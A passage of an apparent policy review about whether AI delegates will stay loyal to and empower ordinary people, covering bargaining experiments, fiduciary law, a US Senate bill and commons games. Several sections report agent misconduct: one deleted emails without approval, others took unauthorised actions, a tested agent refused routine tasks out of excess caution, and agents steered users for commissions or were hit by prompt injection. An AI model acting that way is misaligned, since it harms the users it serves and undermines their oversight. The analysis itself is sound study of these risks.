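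Kulveit expects AI to help companies more than individuals. Someone who sues a large company today can sometimes outsmart it, because the company can't think much better than its best employees. Once computers can do the thinking, the company can buy more of it. Kulveit would expect to lose if he used a cheap model against a company using a better one with far more computing power.

Companies also have more to gain than individuals from replacing human brains with AI. Kulveit bets that it is "easier to upload Google, than to upload you". Departments lose information as they pass it on, and decisions wait for busy managers. A company of AI agents could avoid much of this. An individual would gain less, because a person's brain is already good at being that person.

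A law could limit companies to agents no better than an ordinary citizen's, but a company could still run thousands of them with one goal and shared information. The agents of forty tenants would serve forty people with different needs. One tenant might want a new boiler, another more time to pay her rent, and a third only her deposit back because she is moving out. The landlord could settle with each of them separately, even if every agent served its tenant loyally. Kulveit sees this as a reason to develop coordination tools faster, though he doesn't claim that they would close the gap in bargaining power.

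He admits that the advantage of stronger agents is uncertain. His research group tried to study how AIs of different abilities bargain, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. There is also a limit to what a better negotiator can win. A landlord's agent might get a tenant to pay the most she would accept, but unless it deceives her, it can't make her pay more while she is free to go elsewhere. A company with strong agents could instead weaken her alternatives, for example by buying the neighbouring buildings or lobbying against rent caps.

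Kulveit still wants people to have delegates, since otherwise only companies and states would have them. But he thinks people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

### The agents that governments would allow

Duvenaud, Kulveit's co-author and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, doubts that governments would let citizens have fully loyal agents. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that almost everyone agrees AI shouldn't help people build bombs, but that it is less clear whether it should help them organise a really effective protest or remove a government they have good reason to dislike. He thinks governments might keep AI that does whatever they say and leave everyone else with "hobbled civilian versions".

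Most of the help people need is harmless. An AI agent can read a lease or compare pension funds without knowing how to attack a computer network. But a government that feared its citizens would worry most about their ability to gather 10,000 strangers in a day, which coordination tools are designed to help them do. The prediction that governments will restrict these tools is more convincing for dictatorships than for countries where courts can overrule the government.

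Duvenaud thinks democracies would come under pressure too. If 30% or 40% of people had no work, they would have time to protest every day, and if they lived on government payments, they would have a strong reason to. The government would also have less reason to leave them alone. Duvenaud believes Canada's public health officials would have preferred longer lockdowns during the Covid pandemic, and that the government ended them because the economy needed people back. He also mentions a fire-season ban in New Brunswick's woods that stopped people going for walks but still allowed industrial work.

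These examples suggest that economic need protects freedom, but voters and courts may also have protected it. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, doubted that countries would compete fiercely enough to make a prime minister take away rights that a fairly wealthy population wanted to keep.

Even without repression, a society full of competing AI agents might have to spend heavily on policing them. Duvenaud compares this to the body maintaining an immune system to stop cancer cells from multiplying at its expense. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin calls the cost high but gives no estimate, and the comparison doesn't show that the cost would grow over time. Whoever did the policing would also gain power over everyone's agents, including those of tenants and protesters.

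### The intelligence curse

The Intelligence Curse, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that powerful people and institutions invest in ordinary people because it is profitable. The name comes from the "resource curse" of oil states. A government funded by AI revenue would have less reason to pay for good schools, and companies would have less reason to train people or pay them well.

Investment in human skills may stop before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. If a law firm expects AI to handle its contracts in five years, it has little reason to train beginners now, and students who expect the same will study something else. Five years later the firm has few lawyers with good judgement, so it may have to rely on AI even if well-trained lawyers would have done better.

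Drago and Laine still think technology can help. They want to harden the world against AI catastrophes, partly because security threats lead to calls for centralised control. They also want to spread AI widely, starting with tools that make workers more productive and later giving everyone AI that serves them personally. Finally, they want to make institutions more democratic.

Drago and Laine doubt that institutional reform would last by itself, because the intelligence curse could weaken institutions while people are still reforming them. So they also want technology that keeps people economically relevant. Kulveit thinks technology isn't enough by itself, because companies and states will have it too. Both objections seem right. If they are, the work on tools and institutions has to happen at the same time, while firms and governments still need people.

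### Shifted burdens

When people use a system that still serves them to correct one that doesn't, they come to depend more on the first. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifted burdens, and the danger of replacing wages with government payments is one example.

Culture can create the same problem. If people asked the state to protect them from harmful AI propaganda, officials would gain power over what voters read. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that one part of society will restrain another. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes.

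Many of the proposed tools also depend on the state, so they would fail if it stopped serving people. Krier's clean air fees need courts to enforce them, Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund public models, and a tenant's agent can cite a rent cap only while the law sets one.

People have always relied on the state, but without wages they would suffer much more if it failed them. Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI-assisted coups, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* and the discussion below it that people already depend completely on the state to enforce their rights. A commenter replies persuasively that someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

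### Three premises

The sceptics' argument comes down to three premises:

1. Tools give people more ability or a stronger voice, but not more leverage.
2. Lasting influence depends on leverage.
3. AI removes people's leverage.

If all three are true, tools can't preserve people's influence for long.

The first claim is too strong, because tools can increase people's leverage while institutions still have some use for those people. A pledge that brings forty tenants together gives them leverage that none of them had alone, and AI that complements workers gives them leverage by making firms need them more. But tools can't replace that leverage once institutions have no use for people. A pledge doesn't help tenants whose landlord would rather sell to a data-centre company, and software can't make a firm need someone who adds nothing to what AI does alone.

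The second premise has some historical support. Duvenaud cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of why Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s. In his account, armies with muskets were beating armies of knights and poorly armed peasants, and the musket armies needed a better-educated population to draw on. The elites resisted education but had to compete. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Von Knebel (2026) similarly attributes modern democracy to an unusual set of conditions that may not last.

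Yet Kulveit's own remedy is a state that empowers its citizens even if it no longer needs them. That state would be impossible if people could have no influence without bargaining power. The sceptics can therefore consistently claim only that influence without bargaining power is fragile. That is still a serious worry, but good laws and tools might preserve people's influence for a long time.

On the third premise, AI has not yet removed experienced workers' leverage. Even if it did, people could still own property and vote.

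### Ownership

Davidson argues that if AI did all the work, the income would go to the owners of capital, who would be people by default. AI could invest it for them, and if AIs somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax that money at more than 50%. To avoid dependence on yearly payments, he suggests that the state give everyone money to invest and that the law let them spend only the returns.

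Suppose a woman receives $250,000 that earns 8% a year. She can spend $20,000 a year indefinitely. If she does, and other owners reinvest everything, their capital grows by 8% a year while hers stays the same. After 20 years, her share of the total is about 21% of what it was (1/1.08^20 ≈ 0.21). She is no poorer and nobody has stolen from her, but she has much less say in how the economy is run.

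Duvenaud worries that people who merely own things will miss out on new wealth. English aristocrats owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet most of the new money went to others. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours in August 2025, ordinary savers could not buy shares in Anthropic or xAI directly. Davidson replies that such barriers favor the people who are allowed to invest, not AIs.

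In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors argued that people can own income in name only. For example, Britain's tax authority collects revenue for the King, who now has little say in how the government spends it. Another commenter thought the execution of Charles I made kings a poor example of power being lost unnoticed.

Owners have leverage because they can sell or refuse to invest. But a government can confiscate property more easily than skill, because it can seize a factory but cannot easily make an unwilling programmer work well. Many people also own very little. Davidson accepts that wealth would probably become highly concentrated, and he finds it convincing that most people could lose power while a few owners, executives and officials kept theirs. He disagrees with the paper mainly about whether those few would lose power too, so his objection offers little reassurance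 to people without property.

### Votes

People don't need work or wealth to vote, and Norway's voters have kept control of an oil-rich government. But Duvenaud doubts that voters get a say when governments feel they have no choice. He claims nobody has held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. Switzerland came close in 1962, when its voters rejected a ban on them, but the countries that built the weapons didn't ask their voters. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise that humans will stay in charge and then back down, because a country that slowed automation would fall behind.

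An election also needs people to enforce the result. If someone announces on the radio that he is the new president, soldiers and officials can phone each other, find out that he isn't and refuse to obey him. Duvenaud points out that with an army of robots, only the few people with administrator access might know who was in charge. This is a good reason to keep people in some government and military posts even after machines could do the work better.

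### Whether people would notice in time

Davidson thinks people could deal with much of the problem as it appears. A coup may be over before anyone can respond, but gradual disempowerment would give people years to study it with AI's help. Leaders would want truthful AI advisers, which would warn them. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so they might be able to agree on limits. He guesses that if AI did what its developers intended, a future in which everyone lost power would be about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

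Duvenaud agrees that good advice is the biggest reason for hope, but says people can see a disaster coming and still fail to stop it. Many saw the First World War approaching, and their efforts to prevent it may have made it more likely. Duvenaud is far more pessimistic than Davidson. According to Wiblin's summary, Duvenaud sees a 70–80% chance that the world will have lost much of what humanity values by 2100. That figure also covers faster kinds of AI takeover, and it would fall to 5–10% if he thought a world of flourishing competitors to humanity was valuable.

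Leaders may not take good advice, either. A commenter on Davidson's post asked why today's politicians so often appoint bad advisers. Davidson describes a future in which people prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells people they are losing control. He doubts things would go that far, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check what it says, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects.

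Slow change helps only if people can still act when the danger becomes obvious. Lawyers who strike while their firm needs them may win a say in how it uses AI, but few will want to strike over jobs they haven't lost. Once most of them have been replaced, the danger will be obvious, but the firm may be able to ignore a strike by the rest. In Duvenaud's view, people now have a lot of influence but coordinate badly. AI may make coordination easier while their influence declines, and he doesn't know which will happen first. Davidson's suggestion to postpone the work until the problem is clear therefore seems risky.

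### The questions in dispute

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their posts imply. They part on these questions:

- Will an ordinary person's agent be loyal to her, and strong enough to face the agents of companies and governments?
- Will better agents help large, divided groups act together, or mainly help organisations that already have a single goal?
- When AI helps citizens deliberate, will those in power change their decisions?
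- Can regulators and watchdogs with AI keep up with firms run by AI?
- Can anyone measure a loss of influence early enough to reverse it?
- Will tools that make workers more valuable go on to replace them?
- Can technology that strengthens people advance as fast as technology that displaces them?
- Will governments respect the property and votes of people whose work they no longer need?

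## Whether AI delegates serve their users, and serve them equally

Kulveit expects to lose if he sends a cheap agent to bargain with a better one. But even a clever agent can fail its user by working partly for someone else. The evidence about weak agents is so far better than the evidence about disloyal ones.

### Anthropic's office market

Krier acknowledged that people with stronger models got better deals in a test at Anthropic, which the company describes in *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's Claude agent then traded on the company's Slack, writing listings, haggling in ordinary English and closing deals without checking with its owner.

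Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants didn't learn which until they had completed a survey. Agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods, including snowboards and ping-pong balls, to exchange.

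In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are large differences when the median price is $12. The average person in the real market took part in 5.4 deals (186 × 2 / 69), so losing $2.50 on each would cost about $13 out of a $100 budget. In the most striking case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku selling.

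Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the $6 difference was not statistically significant once Anthropic adjusted for asking prices. Buyers who did this didn't pay less. So people with a weak model could not make up for that disadvantage just by telling their agent to bargain hard.

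People with Haiku agents also didn't seem to notice that they were doing worse. Participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Twenty-eight coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time.

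Anthropic worries that people with worse agents might not realise they are worse off. Another explanation is that people at an AI company may not care about three dollars on a second-hand item. The survey showed them their results from all four markets, so they could compare them. A tenant who overpaid by £100 a month would care, but she would never see how much less she would have paid with a better agent.

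The participants were volunteers from one firm who traded cheap goods with colleagues, and nobody was trying to trick anyone's agent. Anthropic tested only two models, both its own, so the results can't show whether Krier is right to suspect that the advantage shrinks as models improve.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which agents shop on behalf of customers among competing businesses. All the models they tested had a strong tendency to accept the first proposal they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If real agents behave like this, a company could win customers by paying for faster servers instead of making a better offer, even if every customer's agent is loyal.

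### Access, quality and number

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible gaps between people into differences in the availability, quality and quantity of their agents. Availability is whether someone can use an agent, which depends on price, language, skill and local law. It also takes more than access to a good model, because a working agent needs software around the model and connections to other services.

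The quality of an AI delegate includes its speed, reliability, temperament and access to tools as well as its intelligence. If a letting agency's booking system doesn't accept requests from a tenant's AI delegate, even a brilliant delegate can only tell her to phone the agency.

Quantity is how many agents someone can run. An insurer might put ten agents on every disputed claim while the claimant can afford one. Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that several limited agents can outperform a single better one, particularly if they use different models or tools. But near-identical agents soon repeat each other's work. This limits what a company gains from running thousands of copies of one agent on the same problem, though it could still assign each copy to a different customer.

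Agents could also narrow existing gaps. Rich people already have lawyers and brokers, so an agent that fills in forms and finds unclaimed benefits would most help people who have neither. Sharp and colleagues expect most people to get basic agents, but they expect inequality to continue in the most valuable uses. A family claiming a benefit loses nothing if a richer family has a better agent, but it would be at a disadvantage when negotiating with that family or facing it in a lawsuit.

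### A public agent four months behind

A government that funded a public model, as Kapoor and colleagues want, could save much of the cost by starting from an open model. The developer of an open model publishes its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) so that anyone can run it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months.

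A four-month lag hardly matters for a benefits form or a rent cap, since the rules rarely change that fast, but it could matter a lot against an opponent. OpenAI's estimate of how many two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents complete alone doubled in the seven months to October, so a model four months old may be much less capable. If the lag stays constant, a public agent will keep improving but still face better opponents.

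The lag may also understate the disadvantage, because it compares models rather than whole services. Sharp and colleagues point out that once the weights are free, the constraints are computing power, engineering and expertise, and that rich organisations have more of all three. A government could rent a closed model to avoid running one itself, but the supplier would control updates and could limit access.

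A public agent also has a conflict of interest when its user is in a dispute with the government. A tenant might trust it in a dispute with her landlord but not in an appeal against the benefits office. The state already pays public defenders to oppose its own prosecutors, an arrangement that depends on the defenders' legal duty to their clients. A public agent would need a similar duty, and probably an operator independent of the departments it might have to challenge.

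### How agents come to serve someone else

Recommendation algorithms gave platforms some control over what people see. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, warns that agents could also give platforms control over what people do.

Commissions are the simplest reason an AI delegate can fail to serve its user. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the hypothetical example of an AI travel agent that books an affiliated hotel without mentioning a cheaper one with better reviews. Suppose the affiliated hotel costs $200 and pays the agent's maker a 15% commission, while an equally good hotel costs $160 and pays nothing. The maker earns $30 by steering the traveller to the affiliated hotel, and she pays $40 more than she needed to.

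A company can also favour its own services. In April 2025 Amazon introduced Buy for Me, an agent that buys from other websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app, and in May 2026 it made the agent part of Alexa for Shopping. Genasci Smith and colleagues complain that Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. They show that Amazon has a reason to steer people towards its own products, but they don't show that it does so.

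An agent that can read someone's email, bank statements and medical appointments may infer that she is in financial trouble or that her memory is failing, even if she never told the agent. If she were looking for a flat and the agent's maker told landlords the most she would pay, she could lose money even if the agent negotiated as well as it could.

Outsiders can also turn an agent against its user. A seller might fill a product page with content that persuades agents, or hide instructions in it (prompt injection). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects that legitimate advertising will be hard to distinguish from interference.

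Some failures by AI agents benefit nobody, and removing every commission would not prevent them. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta reported that her agent had deleted emails although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for approval. Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues.

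### Testing for loyalty

Stanford and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports are working on agents designed to be loyal to their users, a project described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*. They plan a neutral rating service that would tell people how well an agent performs and what duties it meets. They are also working on ways for an agent to prove whom it acts for, and for the user to withdraw its authority to act.

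*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) describes an early test commissioned by the Stanford initiative. Greenwood gave OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini a written contract listing its duties, along with a user's spending limits and preferences, and tested it on 40 consumer scenarios and seven business ones. Another model judged the answers, passing 33 of the consumer scenarios and all seven business ones.

The results provide very little evidence about conflicts of interest, because only three scenarios included a conflict that the scoring software could check. The agent passed all three, but an agent that took the kickback half the time would also pass all three one time in eight. One of the passes was also doubtful, because the agent was supposed to disclose any affiliates when it recommended televisions and did not do so explicitly.

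All seven failures came from too much caution. When asked to recommend a restaurant, the agent replied that it was authorised only to deal with approved vendors such as Apple and Amazon. It also refused to estimate the value of a 2018 Honda Civic. Greenwood concludes that a model told to be loyal also needs to understand that doing the job is part of its duty.

In another scenario, the agent was supposed to disclose a 5% referral commission on project-management software, but it refused to help. An earlier version of the scoring software still passed the agent on conflicts of interest because the software detected no compensation. Greenwood corrected this, and the software now records that the check didn't apply.

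The model was small and old by the standards of 2026, and the test didn't cover long conversations or attempts to manipulate the agent. More importantly, Greenwood tested whether a model is loyal when instructed to be, whereas the worry is that a company will instruct its agent to favour a partner. A rating service could test for that by sending the same requests to many commercial agents and checking whether they recommend a product more often when the agent's maker earns a commission on it. Project Deal used a similar method, comparing sales of the same bike by different models, and found a difference that didn't show up in the participants' ratings.

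### Making developers fiduciaries

A company could promise loyalty in its contract, but Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none did. The terms mostly leave the risk of relying on the model with the user. Companies that sell software to law firms often accept a limited duty to act as the firm's confidential agent, because otherwise lawyers might lose the legal privilege that protects what clients tell them. These companies have to accept the duty to get the firms' business, but a single consumer doesn't have that leverage.

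Genasci Smith and colleagues would therefore impose a duty of loyalty by law, an obligation to act in the user's best interests and free of undisclosed conflicts. It would bind the companies that develop and deploy agents, because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. They doubt that courts would extend existing agency law this far without a statute. Companies would have at least four obligations:

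- Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
- Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests.
- Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
- Get her approval before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

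The brief argues that disclosure alone would not be enough, because it helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and a better alternative to choose. A user may never see the hotels her agent rejected. The brief would start with health care and finance, where professionals already owe duties to patients and clients.

### The AI AGENT Act

A loyal agent is of little use if websites block it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how platforms block or degrade users' agents through technical barriers, terms of service and lawsuits. In the paper's view, Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity points to an emerging standard under which an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. Some companies fear that fewer human visitors will mean less advertising revenue, according to *Sen. Mark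 Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

On 29 June 2026, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, released a draft bill that addresses both access and loyalty. In *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), his office argued that without clear rules, dominant platforms could restrict rival agents and steer users towards their own products.

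The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Users could appoint an agent to shop, post and manage their settings, and the platform would have to let the agent do so on the same terms as the user. A platform could charge fees in proportion to its costs and set security standards, but agents' providers could challenge the fees and standards before the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

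In return, an agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause her foreseeable harm or ignore her reasonable expectations. It would have to keep records of what it did and show them to her on request. Its provider could not use her data for advertising, profiling or sale. Because people routinely click "agree" without reading, no contract or consent form could waive these duties, which makes the draft stricter than the Stanford brief.

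Providers would have to register with the FTC, which could remove them for breaking the rules. Even someone running an agent only for herself would count as a provider, which would burden people using open models at home. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. This suits the problem well, because an agent could secretly cost 100,000 people $3 each, doing $300,000 of harm that hardly any of them would notice or sue over.

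Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*. Davis Wright Tremaine lists it as pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its prospects this year look poor. In September Warner told Reuters, in *'I'm not a doomer'*, that "a set of safety protocols" was the only thing Congress could get done in the short term. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress sits in January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

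### Objections to a duty of loyalty

One objection is that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, replies that the duty can fall on the companies that build and deploy the agent, which seems a sufficient answer. He also considers the worry that a fiduciary agent would be paternalistic, for example by refusing to discuss vaping because it is unhealthy. He thinks it could warn people and still give them the information. The refusals in Greenwood's test suggest that this balance is hard to achieve in practice, though a newer model might do better.

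Erickson answers the complaint that such a duty is impractical by arguing that law firms and medical practices already manage it. But a law firm generally can't represent both sides in a dispute, while an AI company may simultaneously supply agents to the tenant, her landlord and the rival applicants. In Project Deal, Anthropic's models acted for both parties in every deal. A strict rule against this would split the market between suppliers, and one side would often have to switch agents before negotiating. A looser rule would have to keep each user's secrets from the other side's agent and stop the company from favouring whichever customer pays it more.

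A loyal agent may still make mistakes, such as booking a far more expensive hotel than the user expected when she asked for "a good hotel in New York". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation. Providers that fear open-ended liability might make their agents ask permission for everything.

Loyalty would not make agents equal either. Warner's draft would require the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person, and an agent running on Haiku could meet that standard and still sell the bike for $38.

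The hardest objection is that the bill might leave people who can't pay with a worse agent or none. Shahidi and colleagues think agents may end up free and funded by advertising, but Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees, which the draft allows. A free agent that steers its users also costs them money, though, and they can't see how much. Banning steering and publicly funding basic agents would avoid the choice between steering and unequal access, provided the government is willing to fund agents that will sometimes be used against it.

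## Whether better agents make collective action easier

Even if forty tenants all have loyal agents, they still have to act together. Duvenaud doubts that such agents would solve this problem in people's favour, though he isn't certain. He thinks much depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. His example is neighbouring polities in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race or find cleverer ways to threaten each other.

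### What stops an arms race from ending

Suppose two towns each spend £10 million a year on weapons and would be just as safe if each spent £5 million. Several obstacles could keep them from agreeing to this:

- Finding a partner and talking take time and money. AI can remove most of this cost, but neighbouring towns already know each other, so it was never their main problem.
- Each town has private information, such as how strong it is and how much it fears a war. It may gain by exaggerating, and an AI diplomat can exaggerate too.
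- Neither town can commit itself. Each could sign a treaty and re-arm in secret, and no court stands above them. AI helps only if it lets each town check what the other is doing.
- They disagree about shares, because each wants the other to make the larger cut.

Better diplomats could make the conflict over shares worse. One might announce that its town's factories will automatically keep making weapons unless the other town cuts twice as much. If only one town does this, the other may give in, but if both do, neither can back down. Duvenaud worries about such races to commit first. He also suggests that less sophisticated diplomats might reject a complicated power-sharing deal because they fear it would eventually leave them powerless.

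### Deals that private information prevents

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private information can prevent mutually beneficial deals even when communicating takes no time or effort. In their model, only the buyer knows the most they would pay, only the seller knows the least they would accept, and neither can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. According to *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023), no voluntary procedure can ensure that they trade whenever both would gain, unless an outsider covers some of the losses.

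Suppose the most a tenant would pay and the least a landlord would accept are each equally likely to be any figure from £1,000 to £1,400 a month. Each secretly writes down a rent. If hers is at least as high as his, she pays the average of the two.

A tenant willing to pay up to £1,200 has reason to write a lower figure, because it may get her a lower rent. If both sides bluff as profitably as they can, she writes about £1,167. A landlord who would accept as little as £1,050 writes about £1,133, and they settle halfway between, at £1,150. But a landlord who would accept no less than £1,120 writes £1,180, which is more than the tenant's figure, so they make no deal, even though any rent between £1,120 and £1,200 would suit them both.

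On a scale from 0 to 1, call the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c. With these bluffs they trade only if v − c is at least 1/4, which is £100 in the example. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure without a subsidy does better on average. When v and c are uniform, a gap of d = v − c has probability density 1 − d, so the expected gains are:

every worthwhile trade: ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 0 to 1 = 1/6

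best procedure without a subsidy: ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

The best procedure therefore captures about 84% of the possible gains. It loses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the ones with the smallest gains. For every worthwhile deal to go through, an outsider would have to contribute an average of £67 a month for each pair that negotiates, a subsidy as large as the total gain from the deals.

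Faster agents don't change these figures, because the calculation already assumes that communication takes no time or effort. Shrewder agents might even lose more deals than people do, because real people sometimes just say what they want, whereas the theory assumes that both sides bluff perfectly. But the best procedure is often unintuitive and too complex to use in practice, according to *A Note on the Gains from Trade of the Random-Offerer Mechanism* (2021). Software might be able to use it even when people can't.

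The loss can be larger when the limits aren't uniform, but Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure always captures at least half of the possible gains. Hardly anyone today makes the tiny deals that Krier has in mind, so capturing even half of their gains would be an improvement.

### Repeated dealing, reputation and proof

Myerson and Satterthwaite's result covers a single deal, but landlords let flats repeatedly. If a landlord turns down £1,167 and then lets the flat to someone else for £1,130, he reveals that he was bluffing, and tenants' agents could keep a record of it. People who bargain often have a reputation to protect, so they have more reason not to bluff than a tenant who moves every five years.

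Verified disclosure could help with facts that leave records, such as a landlord's costs or a rival offer, but no record shows how much a tenant likes a flat. Her agent could prove what maximum rent she told it she would pay, but she could have lied to it. If she did prove her true maximum, the deal would go ahead, but the landlord could take nearly all the benefit.

### Testing Krier's bargaining club

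If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, any one of them can demand an absurdly high price. Krier suggests that homeowners form a voluntary bargaining club. Each privately states the least they would accept, and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the same payment for everyone. He argues that honesty is the homeowners' best strategy, because overstating their minimum may prevent the deal and won't increase their payment.

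He is wrong about the household with the highest minimum price, which can gain by overstating it. Suppose nine households would accept £10,000 each and a tenth would accept £30,000. If all ten must agree and all receive the same amount, they have to ask for £30,000 each, or £300,000 in total. The tenth household gets only its minimum if it is honest, but if it claims to need £45,000 and the developer can afford £450,000, every household gets £15,000 more.

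How much to pad depends on what the household believes about the developer. If the most he would pay per household is equally likely to be anything up to £100,000, stating a price p gains the tenth household on average:

(p − 30,000) × (1 − p/100,000)

This is highest at p = £65,000, which cuts the chance of a deal from 70% to 35%.

A good deal can also fail when everyone is completely honest. A developer willing to pay £250,000 can't meet the £300,000 demand, although the ten households together need only £120,000. Paying each household its own minimum would solve this, but then every household would have a reason to overstate its minimum. In Krier's example of 10,000 residents and a factory, the most demanding resident would set the price for everyone.

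A household does best to report its true minimum when the figure it gives can't affect its own payment. This holds if the developer makes one final offer and the software only checks whether it meets every minimum. It also holds if he needs only eight of the ten homes and pays each seller the ninth-lowest minimum. The second rule doesn't work for an ugly building, because all ten households would have to look at it. *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups* (2023) studies trades in which everyone on a side shares one outcome and one payment, and suggests that having many people on each side may offer a way around Myerson and Satterthwaite's result.

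Homeowners can also hold out by not joining. If the nine cheaper households settle for a total of £90,000 and the developer would pay £250,000 for the whole street, the last household can demand almost £160,000. Everyone would like to be the last to settle, so the club may never form.

Krier's remedies include charging owners a regular fee based on the price they claim and making people who block a project compensate those who lose out as a result. A 2% annual fee on a £1 million claim would be £20,000, which should deter most bluffs. But it would also penalise a pensioner who truly doesn't want the building, and few holdouts would pay it voluntarily. A law that let a large majority bind the rest would be simpler. The club would need a government to enforce any of these rules.

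### Agents in shared rivers and orchards

Experiments offer some direct evidence on Duvenaud's question, because researchers can test more and less capable models on the same game. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60% before its members divided it equally. Agents could also join a group whose members paid to reward or punish each other. Llama 3.3, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. People in a similar experiment contributed 18.3.

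Those models are now old, and newer results don't show that smarter agents always cooperate less. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in teams of five identical agents that couldn't talk to each other. Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps.

In one game, agents ate apples that grew only while someone cleaned a river. In nearly every team, fewer agents cleaned as the trials went on. In the other game, apples grew back only if other apples remained nearby, and every team eventually stripped the orchard. Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games and kept its orchard alive much longer than the other models. But its agents also learned to stop conserving apples. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

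Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. Claude's agent kept cleaning the river while two others almost stopped, so the team did well, but Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies. In the orchard, it gave up and ate as fast as everyone else. One generous agent could supply a public good but couldn't protect a resource that four others were using up. The study used only three random set-ups per game, and the ban on talking removed the communication that coordination tools are meant to provide.

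Group size matters too. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three small models write strategies for users who asked for either selfish or public-spirited behaviour. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever earned more. The table shows the resulting welfare, where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% is the best.

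| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Using a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Part of this decline comes from the games' payoffs. In the public-goods game, an agent that contributes £1 gets back 50p in a group of four but only about 3p in a group of 64. But with many real public goods, too, each contributor's return shrinks as the group grows. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites a related finding that instructions selected for individual success became selfish, while those selected for their group's success stayed cooperative.

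### Contracts and mediators

Agents cooperate much more when they can make binding commitments. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games. All six consistently acted selfishly in one-off games with no mechanism to support cooperation. The researchers then added repeated play, reputations, mediators or contracts.

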